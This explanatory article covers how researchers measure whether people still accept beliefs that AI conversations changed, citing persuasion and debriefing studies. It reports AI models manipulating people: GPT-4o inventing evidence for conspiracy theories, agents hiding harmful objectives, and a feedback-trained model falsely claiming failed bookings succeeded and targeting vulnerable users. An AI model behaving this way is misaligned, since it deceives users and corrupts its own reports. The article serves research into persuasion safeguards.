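# Asking people, after a debrief, whether they still accept a belief that an AI conversation changed

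## What a post-debrief endorsement rating is and why it is collected

A post-debrief endorsement rating is a person's answer when asked whether they still accept a change in their belief or preference after learning how an AI caused it. Researchers collect it in experiments on persuasion by chatbots. It is the last in a sequence of steps and means little without the earlier ones.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, follow one participant through most of the sequence. The participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, that the government spreads chemtrails (chemicals supposedly released from aircraft) to control behavior. They rated their confidence in it at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is the baseline. They then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue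 for the theory. GPT-4o endorsed it and invented evidence for it, and the participant went from tentative worry to calling for people to stand up to those in power. Right after the conversation, they rated their confidence at 99.

This kind of conversation is a persuasion dialogue, in which an AI tries to move a person's belief or preference towards a set position. Here the position was an assigned stance, the side of a question that the AI has instructions to argue regardless of the evidence. In other studies the AI has a hidden objective, a goal it doesn't tell the person about, such as getting them to spend more. In either case it may use tactics, which are ways of influencing someone, such as flattery or playing down the alternatives. The belief shift is the second rating minus the first. The shift of 50 points in this case is extreme, since the average participant in the same situation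 moved 11.9 points.

Researchers then debrief participants by telling them about the hidden parts of the study. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) summarizes the American Psychological Association's guidelines, under which psychologists should explain any deception as soon as possible and take reasonable steps to correct misconceptions. The chemtrails participant learned that the AI had misled them, and GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Their third rating was 10.

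From the three ratings one can calculate the retained share, the part of the belief shift still present after the debrief, as a fraction of the original shift:

retained share = (third rating − first rating) / (second rating − first rating)

This participant's retained share is (10 − 49) / (99 − 49), or −0.78. It is negative because they ended up believing the theory less than they did at the start. If they had finished at 74, their retained share would have been 0.5.

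The third rating measures how strongly the person holds the belief but not what they think of the change, so a full measurement adds endorsement questions. Belief endorsement is a person's acceptance, after the debrief, of the belief or preference they now hold. Method endorsement is their acceptance of how the AI brought it about. A person can give one without the other. Neither is retrospective consent, which is permission sought from a person for something already done to them.

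A high third rating is a poor substitute for these questions because people can keep a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited, which is called belief perseverance. Greenspan and Loftus showed people a film of a theft, planted false details about it, and debriefed some of them. About a week later, some of the debriefed participants still endorsed the false details. A person can still hold a belief after a debrief because they reconsidered it and kept it, or because the correction didn't work.

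### Why the size of the shift is not enough

Persuasion can work through reasons a person can weigh. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as often working covertly, by obscuring what the influencer wants or by using emotional and cognitive weaknesses to get past scrutiny. The two differ in how they change a belief, which a pair of slider ratings does not record.

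The experiments by Costello and colleagues show how little we can learn from the average shift in belief. In the first, 1,092 people each discussed a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. Belief fell by 12.1 points on average when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with the ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points and rose by 11.9. An automated fact-check of that experiment rated 4.5% of the model's main factual claims as false when it argued against the theories and 22.8% when it argued for them. About nine in ten of the theories were themselves false. So the two groups' beliefs moved about equally far, even though one group heard few false claims and the other heard many, usually in support of a false theory.

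This equality holds only for averages. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved 40 points or more when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate claims, its arguments for conspiracies moved people by 4.55 points, while its arguments against them still moved people by about 11. But a researcher who knows only that someone's belief moved by 12 points cannot tell which kind of conversation moved it.

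Ratings of the conversation collected before the debrief do not solve the problem, because misled participants can be more satisfied than the others. In the first experiment, participants whose AI argued for a conspiracy theory rated its arguments as stronger than did participants whose AI argued against one (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also reported hearing more new information and found the AI more collaborative. The two groups thought it about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that people who already half believe a theory feel affirmed when an AI argues for it and challenged when an AI argues against it.

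### Why AI training makes the question matter

Developers have trained many chatbots partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards answers that get higher ratings. Ratings can go up because the answers have improved or because the model has changed the people who give them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training has rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied. She now endorses the influence, though it would have horrified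 her at the start.

The standard mathematics of training cannot represent this conflict because it scores the AI's actions with a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace that function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions they judge from. The AI's actions can change θ, so designers have to decide which θ to use when scoring those actions, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

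In their second example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob values that action at −100 in his natural state and at +100 once influenced. If training adds up Bob's judgments as he makes them, the AI loses 100 on the first step, recovers it on the second and has a positive total from the third. If training instead scores every step by Bob's final judgment, even the first step counts as +100, so his initial objection doesn't affect the total. Carroll and colleagues liken this final-judgment objective to standard training on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it.

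An endorsement rating also comes from the person as they are after the conversation, so it has part of the same problem. The debrief gives it an advantage over ordinary approval, because someone who has heard what the assistant was doing and why is better placed to object than someone who has only enjoyed the result.

Training AI systems not to influence people at all would rule out much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the AI's goal when preferences can change, and all either could allow undesirable influence or were too cautious to be practical. One definition allows only policies that the person would prefer to inaction from every cognitive state they could reach. In Bob's case, it allows the AI only to do nothing. If no formula separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones, somebody has to judge, and the person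 who changed is an obvious candidate.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide experimental evidence that training can produce the incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from users simulated by other language models. It learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not how often it does so with real people.

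Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Others adopted conspiracy theories that the AI had validated and acted on them in the real world. A post-debrief rating is meant to improve on approval like these thumbs-up ratings, which users gave without being debriefed.

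### The idea behind the rating, and its plainest limit

Researchers collect this rating because influence that a person would reject once informed is suspect. If someone stops accepting a belief after learning about the AI's tactics or hidden objective, their acceptance probably depended on not knowing about them. Acceptance based on good reasons is less likely to disappear. For example, a student who learns that the teacher was ordered to teach a theorem can still believe it because of the proof.

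Rejection after a debrief is a reason to look harder at the influence, but it does not prove that the influence was illegitimate, since people may reject a sound conclusion because they resent the deception. Acceptance is even weaker evidence that the influence was legitimate, because an informed person may simply be wrong, especially about a matter of fact. If the chemtrails participant had stayed at 99 after the debrief and said that they fully accepted their new view, the theory would be no truer. Sharma and colleagues similarly note that someone can judge fully in line with their own values and still have a badly distorted picture of reality.

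### The "Hidden Puppet Master" study

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran a study that comes close to the full procedure, using the kind of everyday advice people seek from chatbots. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each picked a question they could imagine asking a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

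In four of the six groups, GPT-4o had a hidden objective and was instructed never to reveal it. The harmful objectives included making users emotionally dependent on the AI, extracting their private data and steering them towards spending. Each had a prosocial counterpart, such as pointing users to cheaper options. At every turn, the software offered the model three tactics from a list that included guilt, scarcity and appeals to authority, and the model could use one or none. The other two groups talked with a version instructed to stay neutral. The groups came in pairs, and in one group of each pair the AI had a profile of the participant's background, personality and values.

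Shen and colleagues counted a shift as positive when it went in the direction of the hidden objective. The average shifts, in points, were:

| AI's instructions | With personal profile | Without profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden objective | 10.38 | 9.70 |
| Prosocial hidden objective | −0.36 | −2.77 |
| Neutral | −0.50 | 3.45 |

The harmful objectives moved people by about 10 points, while the prosocial ones had no effect distinguishable from zero. The personal profile made no significant difference. Shen and colleagues point out that participants may already have agreed with the prosocial positions, which would leave little room to move. The results therefore don't establish that AI is better at harmful persuasion than at prosocial persuasion. Individual responses varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points in every group.

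Shen and colleagues report an average shift of 5.83 points across the four groups with a hidden objective, compared with 1.44 for the neutral groups. But the four groups' averages in the table have a mean of about 4.2, assuming the groups are similar in size, or 5.8 if the signs of the two prosocial figures are reversed. The pooled figure therefore seems to measure movement towards the statement as worded, and the example statements tend to be worded in the harmful direction ("Overworking can improve life outcomes"). The separate averages are safer to cite than the pooled figure.

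After the second belief rating, participants judged how manipulative the AI had been, without yet knowing its instructions. The researchers then revealed the AI's hidden objective and asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that it "is morally wrong". A full debrief followed. The paper gives the wording of the question about moral wrongness but reports no results for it.

Even with results, the answers would not be endorsement ratings, because the question concerns the AI's goal. A participant could strongly condemn a plan to push people into risky investments and still believe, on reflection, that risky investments are a good idea. Shen and colleagues did not ask for a third belief rating after the reveal, so the study cannot show how much of the 10-point shift would have remained. Later work has tested what happens when people learn the AI's goal. In the follow-up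 by Smith and colleagues, disclosing the AI's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation reduced participants' shift towards its objective by 78% compared with no disclosure. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants learned which products the AI had been promoting and then chose again between keeping a book and taking a dollar.

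## Deciding whether to ask about the belief or about the method

Someone who learns in a debrief that an AI had a hidden objective has to judge both what they now believe and how the AI got them to believe it. The question "Do you still accept the change?" covers both, so the answer is hard to interpret when the two judgments differ.

Suppose four householders ask a chatbot whether a heat pump would cost less to run than their gas boilers. Each needs 10,000 kilowatt-hours of heat a year, which costs £800 with gas, and pays 26 pence per kilowatt-hour for electricity. The chatbot tells them that a heat pump in a house like theirs delivers 3.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, so it would cost £743 a year to run. Before the conversation, all four put the chance that a heat pump would be cheaper at 40%, and afterwards they put it at 73%. In the debrief, they learn that the chatbot's operator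 sells heat pumps and instructed it to win orders without mentioning this.

| Person | Rating after the debrief | Belief | Method | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 73 | Accepts | Accepts | She already had the 3.5 figure from an engineer and only needed help with the sum. She expects a company's chatbot to sell things. |
| Owen | 73 | Accepts | Rejects | He also had the figure from an engineer, and the sum is right. He resents the hidden sales pitch. |
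| Hanna | 40 | Rejects | Accepts | She doesn't mind a sales pitch, but she took the 3.5 figure from the chatbot and no longer trusts it. |
| Karl | 40 | Rejects | Rejects | He took the figure from the chatbot too, and he thinks the operator had no business hiding its interest. |

Owen and Hanna could both answer "no" to the single question, although Owen still thinks a heat pump would save him money and Hanna doesn't. The retained share is 1 for Ruth and Owen and 0 for Hanna and Karl, so it separates people by belief, but it can't distinguish Owen, who objects to what happened, from Ruth, who doesn't.

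### When a bad method is a reason to doubt the belief

Owen's position is consistent because how a claim reached someone need not settle whether it is true. The operator's greed, for example, has no effect on the price of electricity. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim solely by its origin. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, says that a claim's history can be informative without determining its truth.

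Hanna's position is consistent too. Another essay, *The Genetic Fallacy*, points out that origin matters when someone relies on a source they can't check, such as a trusted expert. People trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches for moves, even though they can't repeat the search themselves. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses a similar case, the tendency to sense somebody nearby when leaves rustle, which sometimes misfires when nobody is there. A person who learns that their feeling of being watched came from a misfire has lost their reason for the belief, though somebody may still be watching.

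Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. The odds of a claim after hearing a statement equal the odds before, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of hearing the statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false:

odds after = odds before × P(statement | claim true) / P(statement | claim false)

Hanna's first rating of 40 means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Suppose an honest adviser would quote the 3.5 figure with probability 0.8 if a heat pump would be cheaper for her, and with probability 0.2 if it wouldn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so the odds rise to 2.67 and her rating should go to 73. If a seller would quote 3.5 in either case, the ratio is 1 and her rating should stay at 40. Hanna took the chatbot for an honest adviser and then found out that it was a seller, so she is right to go back to 40. Her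 conclusion did depend on that one figure, because if a heat pump in her house delivers only 3 units of heat per unit of electricity, the yearly bill is £867 and gas is cheaper.

The same calculation shows how far a rating should fall. Learning that the AI would have made the claim whether or not it was true cancels the support that its word gave, but does not count against the claim. A person who drops well below their baseline after hearing only about a hidden objective needs another reason, such as that a determined advocate found no better argument. Otherwise, they may be rating the claim lower because they are annoyed.

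The same difficulty arises when every fact is true but the person relied on the AI to select the facts. Suppose the chatbot had described three local families who cut their bills with a heat pump. If ten families in the area have one and seven of them pay more than before, a seller can still find those three. A fact-check would find no errors. The debrief gives a reason for doubt because the householder let the chatbot choose which families to mention.

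People's accounts of what persuaded them only partly show how much they rely on the AI. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, coded explanations from 584 participants whose belief had fallen. Most cited the facts, evidence and logic that the AI had offered, and far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. But someone who cites a fact from the AI without having checked it is still trusting the AI about that fact. A researcher therefore needs to know where the decisive fact came from and whether the person has any other grounds for believing it.

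### Why preferences need separate treatment

Whether a heat pump will cost Hanna less doesn't depend on what she says about it. But there is usually no outside fact that can show a preference is wrong. So if someone comes to prefer evenings at home after talking to an AI, their informed acceptance of the change counts for more than it would with a factual belief.

Many preferences depend on factual beliefs, though. Someone who wants a heat pump because it is cheaper should reconsider if the savings figure is no longer supported, but someone who wants one because it is quiet need not. Researchers can tell these people apart only by asking why they want one as well as how much.

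Rejecting the method also has different consequences for a preference than for a belief. A listener who learns that a record company paid a radio station to play a song can object to the payment and still like the song. The two judgments don't conflict, because the listener never liked the song on the grounds that the station was honest. But if an AI created a preference by playing down the alternatives, the person has not yet made the comparison that the preference implies. They need to look at the alternatives again before their acceptance means much.

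A changed preference can't be checked against a fact, so an outsider who wants to assess it has to look largely at how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which concerns AI systems that learn from people's shifting moral judgments, separates "legitimate" changes, which a system should follow, from "illegitimate" ones, which it might ignore. Telling them apart requires knowing how the change happened. For instance, a later judgment that reflects fuller deliberation has a better claim to be the person's real view than one that varies at random.

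The person's own view of the mechanism is less reliable here because the AI may have changed the standard they judge by, as it did with Alice and her junk food. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as how far a person still supports a course of events when judging it by their final preferences. Double acceptance is therefore less reassuring for a preference than for a factual belief like Ruth's, which an engineer can confirm.

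### The DISARM experiment

Smith and colleagues' experiment on live disclosure has the most detailed ratings of an AI's conduct and advice before and after a debrief. Their interface, DISARM, warns people about an AI's tactics and hidden incentives while they are still talking to it.

The researchers recruited 500 people in the United States and analyzed the responses of 488, after excluding the rest for reasons such as technical problems. Participants rated the truth of eight statements, such as "Companies generally act in users' best interests", on a scale from 0 to 100, and rated their confidence in each answer. From two to four topics on which they had given low ratings, they then picked the one they would most likely raise with a chatbot. Everyone sent seven to ten messages to the same agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had instructions to steer them towards a harmful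 hidden objective. For 238 participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labels marked the replies that used a tactic. The 250 in the control group saw an ordinary chat window.

The control group moved an average of 15.30 points towards the agent's objective, and the disclosure group moved 3.30. After adjusting for differences between topics, Smith and colleagues estimated that the disclosures reduced the shift by 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Confidence rose by about 11 points in both groups, so the disclosures did not make people less sure of their final views.

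The difference between the groups is more reliable than either shift alone. Because the software chose topics with low starting ratings, some ratings would probably have risen without any persuasion, as unusually low scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. That rise should be about the same in both groups and so cancel out of the 12-point difference, but it still affects the 78% reduction, which is calculated as if the agent caused the whole of each shift.

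After the conversation but before any debrief, participants rated the agent and its advice on scales from 1 to 7. Smith and colleagues compared the groups using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The groups differed most on how ethical they considered the agent, with an average rating of 4.59 in the control group and 2.81 in the disclosure group (d = −0.85). Trust in the agent's good intentions differed almost as much (d = −0.84). The intention to act on at least some of the advice differed less, averaging 4.24 in the control group and 3.23 in the disclosure group (d = −0.52). The effect on the belief shift was similar, at about half a standard deviation.

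One would expect this pattern if some participants condemned the agent but still found its advice usable. Smith and colleagues only describe the pattern and did not test whether the effects differ by more than chance. Ratings of the agent's capability also had a d of −0.52, so the smaller effect is not unique to planned action.

The researchers then told both groups that they had instructed the agent to use manipulative tactics, and revealed its hidden objective. Participants rated the advice again on the same five items:

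| Statement about the advice | Control: before → after debrief | Disclosure: before → after debrief |
|---|---|---|
| It was accurate | 4.91 → 3.93 | 3.76 → 3.15 |
| It was well-rounded | 4.54 → 3.66 | 3.20 → 2.73 |
| It was biased | 4.30 → 5.28 | 5.55 → 5.85 |
| It could help with my situation | 4.74 → 4.09 | 3.70 → 3.29 |
| I plan to act on some of it | 4.24 → 3.63 | 3.23 → 2.81 |

All ten changes were statistically significant. The control group, which was hearing about the manipulation for the first time, changed its mind more about accuracy, balance and bias. The two groups' changes did not differ significantly on helpfulness and planned action. After everyone knew about the hidden objective, the disclosure group still rated the advice worse on all five items.

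In the control group, the bias rating rose by almost a full point and the intention to act fell by 0.61. On average, participants rated the advice as biased (5.28) but put its helpfulness near the middle of the scale (4.09). Some of them may have been in Owen's position, but we can't tell how many from the averages, because an average near 4 can come from people who are undecided or from a mix of high and low ratings.

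The fall in rated accuracy is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues describe the debrief at this point as covering the agent's instructions and objective, but not which of its claims were false. Participants may have reasoned as Hanna did and stopped trusting claims they had no other grounds for. Or they may have rated all the advice lower because they disliked being manipulated. Asking what their view was based on would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

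Participants never rated the belief again after the debrief, so the experiment cannot show what share of the control group's 15.3-point shift remained. Costello and colleagues did collect a third rating of the belief after their corrective debrief. Ratings of the advice cannot replace a rating of the belief, because a person can decide that an adviser was biased and still believe what the adviser told them.

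One question after the debrief came closer to asking about the belief. It asked whether learning of the hidden incentive had changed participants' opinion about the agent "and/or the information it provided". The groups gave similar answers (d = 0.16, not significant). A participant who thought less of the agent and one who had stopped trusting its information could both have chosen the top of that scale.

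Smith and colleagues also asked about AI assistants in general, at the start of the study and again after the debrief. Agreement that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do fell from 5.03 to 4.52 in the control group and from 4.83 to 4.26 in the disclosure group. Agreement that they have their users' best interests in mind hardly changed in the control group (4.60 to 4.54) but fell from 4.61 to 4.18 in the disclosure group. Participants gave no rating between the conversation and the debrief, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from each. A method question should name the particular AI and what it did, because otherwise answers may reflect this broader loss of trust.

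### Whether opinions of the persuader follow beliefs

In other studies, people's judgments of a persuader sometimes change along with their attitudes and sometimes don't. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some participants first read the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal. Their attitudes moved 6.3 points towards the policy, compared with 13.1 among people who had learned only that they were talking to an AI. Those who read the instructions also rated the campaign's approach as less acceptable, and the two effects were nearly identical in size (d = −0.25 for attitudes and −0.24 for acceptability).

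The contrast with DISARM could have several causes. This chatbot had instructions to argue from facts and evidence, whereas the DISARM agent used manipulative tactics for a harmful end, which gave people more to condemn. The disclosure also came before the conversation, so participants could resist the arguments as they heard them instead of having to revise a belief they had already formed.

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data, people also judged a method partly by whether they liked its conclusion. On the seven-point scale, participants who fully supported the policy from the start rated the campaign's approach about 0.7 points more acceptable than those who started at the midpoint, a difference roughly twice the effect of reading the chatbot's instructions. If many participants endorse the method, it may therefore mean only that many already agreed with the AI, so researchers should compare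 people with similar baseline ratings.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, ran a smaller experiment in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size and adapted its arguments. When participants learned halfway through that the chatbot could read these signals, their ratings of how persuasive it was dropped by an estimated 1.57 points on a seven-point scale, but there was apparently no corresponding drop in how far their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position.

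This result can't establish that disclosure lowers opinions of a persuader while leaving its influence intact. The disclosure always came between the second and third conversations, so tiredness, familiarity with the chatbot or a weaker choice of topic could have contributed to the drop in opinions. Wei and colleagues found no gradual decline that would explain the drop, but they note that only random assignment of the disclosure could settle its cause. With 24 people, the study could also have missed a real difference in how far attitudes moved. After the disclosure, participants rated new conversations, whereas after a debrief they would be reconsidering earlier ones.

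The interviews give a simpler reason to keep the measures apart. One participant said a strong prior opinion had kept them from changing their mind, but also said "I actually thought the points it made were quite valid". A chatbot can also change people's views without seeming more convincing. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants found a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgments about as likeable and convincing as a control chatbot. Those ratings alone would not have shown which chatbot was changing people's values.

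### Satisfaction, autonomy and objection

Research on nudges offers a more developed set of questions about method. A nudge influences people by changing how a choice is presented, for instance by preselecting one option as the default. Critics say that defaults manipulate people. In *Experiencing default nudges*, Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström (2024) asked people who had just experienced a default about this criticism, in three experiments with 2,083 participants.

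In the experiment with real money, participants received a bonus of 20 cents and could keep it or give it to hurricane relief. When donating was the default, 44.4% gave the money away, compared with 25.9% when keeping it was the default. Half of all participants had read beforehand that the layout could influence them, and in which direction. They then rated their experience on nine-point scales:

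| Measure | Donating was the default | Keeping the money was the default |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (felt in control of the choice) | 7.92 | 7.90 |
| Satisfaction with the choice | 8.02 | 7.89 |
| Perceived threat to freedom of choice | 2.95 | 2.54 |
| Objection to the way the choice was laid out | 2.64 | 2.59 |

Only the difference in perceived threat was statistically significant. People noticed the pressure slightly more when the default favored donating, but did not object to it more. A researcher who had asked only whether participants felt pushed might have reported a problem that the participants didn't see as one. A survey therefore needs separate questions about whether people noticed an influence and whether they minded it.

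High ratings of autonomy are weak evidence that a method was harmless. Michaelsen and colleagues acknowledge that people may tend to see their actions as their own, in which case a successful manipulation would leave the rating high. Sympathy for hurricane victims may also have kept objections down. Participants who donated were more satisfied and objected less than those who kept the money, whichever option was the default. This resembles the link between agreement and acceptability in the campaign study. The separation of the measures carries over to persuasion dialogues, but the low objection ratings don't, because a preselected box does far less to a person than an AI that invents evidence or plays on their guilt.

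Researchers can assess a method without relying on the influenced person's opinion of it. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. The researchers had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six AI models, and compared the resulting changes of opinion on 65 policy proposals with those in earlier polls. Average opinions tended to move in similar ways. This is reassuring about the models' overall influence, but Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar changes can come from different mechanisms. Because the comparison uses averages, it also can't show whether a particular participant had good reason to change their mind. Researchers still need the participant's own answers to judge that.

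### A minimum set of questions

Four questions are enough to place each participant in the four-way scheme and to find out whether their rejection of the method gives them reason to doubt the belief. The wording here only indicates the content:

| Question after the debrief | What it measures | Why the other answers can't replace it |
|---|---|---|
| How true is the statement? (same wording and scale as at baseline) | The belief, and from it the retained share | People can condemn the AI or its advice and keep the belief. |
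| Knowing what you know now, do you accept the view you hold? | Belief endorsement | A high rating may be belief perseverance. |
| Was the way this AI tried to influence you acceptable? | Method endorsement | People can keep a belief and object to how they came by it. |
| What does your view now rest on: the AI's word, facts it chose to mention, or something you knew or have checked? | Reliance on the AI | The same objection to the method undermines one person's belief and leaves another's intact. |

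For a preference, the first question should be how much the person wants the thing compared with its alternatives, and the last should be which facts the preference depends on. Approval of the AI's goal needs its own question if the study is about that goal, because a person can approve of cheaper heating and still object to the tactics an AI used to promote it.

Researchers should report how many participants gave each of the four combinations of answers about the belief and the method. Suppose that 50 of 100 participants accept the belief and 50 accept the method. Those totals would be the same whether the 50 who object to the method had all dropped the belief or all kept it.

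## Writing a debrief that people take in

The four questions only work if participants have taken in the debrief before answering. Suppose a fifth householder, Marta, also got the 3.5 figure only from the chatbot, but after the debrief still puts the chance that a heat pump would be cheaper at 73%. Her rating alone doesn't show whether this is a considered view or belief perseverance. Psychologists have studied belief perseverance since the 1970s, partly because they need to know whether debriefs undo the deceptions in their own experiments.

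### How a belief outlives its evidence

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, attribute perseverance partly to the explanations that people build for what they hear. In Marta's case, it could happen like this:

1. The chatbot tells Marta that a heat pump would be cheaper for her.
2. She wonders why and thinks of a reason. Her house is well insulated, so a heat pump could run at a low temperature, where it is most efficient.
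3. This reason now supports the belief by itself, because it concerns her house and not the chatbot.
4. The debrief gives her grounds to distrust the chatbot.
5. When the researchers ask her again, she thinks of the insulation and still finds it convincing.

Marta could sincerely say that her view rests on something she already knew, since the insulation is real. But she looked for a reason on that side only because the chatbot had given her that conclusion to explain. If it had argued for gas, she might have remembered that her radiators are small, which would force a heat pump to run hotter and less efficiently. If she would have found an equally good reason for either conclusion, finding one is almost no evidence for that conclusion, because its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1.

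Anderson and colleagues tested this idea on Stanford students with the question of whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters, on which few people have strong views. In the first experiment, 60 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including how each had answered questions about risky choices. For half, the successful firefighter preferred risks, and for the other half he preferred caution. Everyone wrote a page explaining the connection between risk preference and success. Forty of them then learned that the researchers had made up the evidence, had chosen its direction at random and did not know the true answer.

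The students then estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new situations. Without a debrief, those who had read about a successful risk-taker expected good firefighters to choose it 41.8 percentage points more often than bad ones. Those who had read about a successful cautious firefighter expected good firefighters to choose it 10.9 points less often. After a debrief, these differences averaged 31.7 points more and 5.5 points less, so about 70% of the gap between the two groups remained. When Anderson and colleagues combined this measure with two others, the reduction in the gap was not statistically significant.

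A second experiment, with 60 students, tested whether writing the explanation mattered. The table gives the same measure for groups of ten:

| Group | Successful firefighter took risks | Successful firefighter was cautious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation, no debrief | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explanation, then debrief | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| No explanation, debrief | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

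About 84% of the original gap remained among students who had written an explanation, compared with 45% among those who hadn't. The groups were small, so these percentages are rough, but the effect of explaining was significant on the three measures combined. No group wrote an explanation and then skipped the debrief, so it's unclear whether writing protected the belief from the debrief or made the belief stronger in the first place.

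The kind of explanation may matter too. In the first experiment, some students gave a general cause, for example that a bold firefighter rescues people a cautious one would leave behind. They kept more of their belief than students who had only restated what the files showed. The difference in the second experiment was in the same direction but not significant.

People in a persuasion dialogue have to reply, which gives them many chances to build explanations. The chemtrails participant in Costello and colleagues' study added to the theory by writing that the spraying "looks like it affects more than behavior". People in such conversations probably resemble the students who wrote an explanation more than those who only read the files.

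Misunderstanding doesn't explain the firefighter results. When the researchers talked to the students afterwards, every student could describe the debrief accurately and none doubted it. They thought it had little to do with what they believed, because the connection they had read about seemed correct anyway. One student who had read about a successful risk-taker told the researchers they would never convince anybody of the opposite, though other students in the same experiment had come to believe it.

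Anderson and colleagues accept that keeping a belief can be reasonable in an individual case. A made-up example can draw someone's attention to a real cause, or remind them of good evidence they had neglected. But the two groups kept opposite beliefs about the same question, so they can't both have been right. Each student might have defended their view well, even though chance had decided which view it was.

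### Outcome debriefing and process debriefing

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard reported the classic experiments on this problem in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975). KevinMD's *The power of first impressions* (2023), an excerpt from a book by a lawyer and a psychiatrist, describes the procedure in detail. In the first experiment, 60 women read 25 suicide notes and guessed which were real, after hearing that the average score was about 16. The researchers then gave them false feedback, telling each woman at random that she had got 24, 17 or 10 right.

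The researcher then left each woman alone with her score for a few minutes before explaining that it had nothing to do with her answers. Each woman saw the schedule that had set her score before she arrived, and had to acknowledge that she understood. After that, she estimated how many notes she had really judged correctly and how many she would get right on another attempt. Women who had been given high false scores still gave higher estimates than women who had been given low ones.

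Outcome debriefing tells people that the information they received was false. In their second experiment, which had 144 participants, Ross and colleagues compared it with process debriefing, which also explains why false impressions tend to persist. Some women did a task and received false scores, while other participants watched and overheard the debriefs. After outcome debriefing, both groups continued to judge the women's ability by the false scores. Process debriefing generally removed the women's false impressions of themselves but had less effect on the observers.

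Something besides the explanation of perseverance may also have helped. As KevinMD describes it, process debriefing also revealed the study's true purpose, whereas women in the first experiment had heard that it was about physiological reactions to success and failure. People who know that researchers expect false impressions to persist may also try to show that theirs haven't. The weaker effect on observers suggests that a process debrief should address readers directly and ask them to apply it to their own belief, because they may not make that connection if it only describes other people.

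For the heat pump study, the process part of a debrief might read:

> During the conversation, you may have thought of your own reasons why a heat pump would be cheaper. They can still seem convincing, even though the chatbot prompted you to look for them. If it had argued for gas, you might have found reasons for gas just as easily. Some of your reasons may be good ones. Before you answer, please consider which of them would have convinced you without the chatbot.

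This wording leaves open whether the belief is true. Ross and colleagues could tell every participant that her score was meaningless, but a heat pump may really be cheaper for Marta. If the debrief pressed her to give up the belief, her next rating would measure how persuasive the debrief was. Ross and colleagues studied impressions of ability, so a researcher should pilot a text like this before relying on it for other beliefs.

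### When a standard debrief falls short

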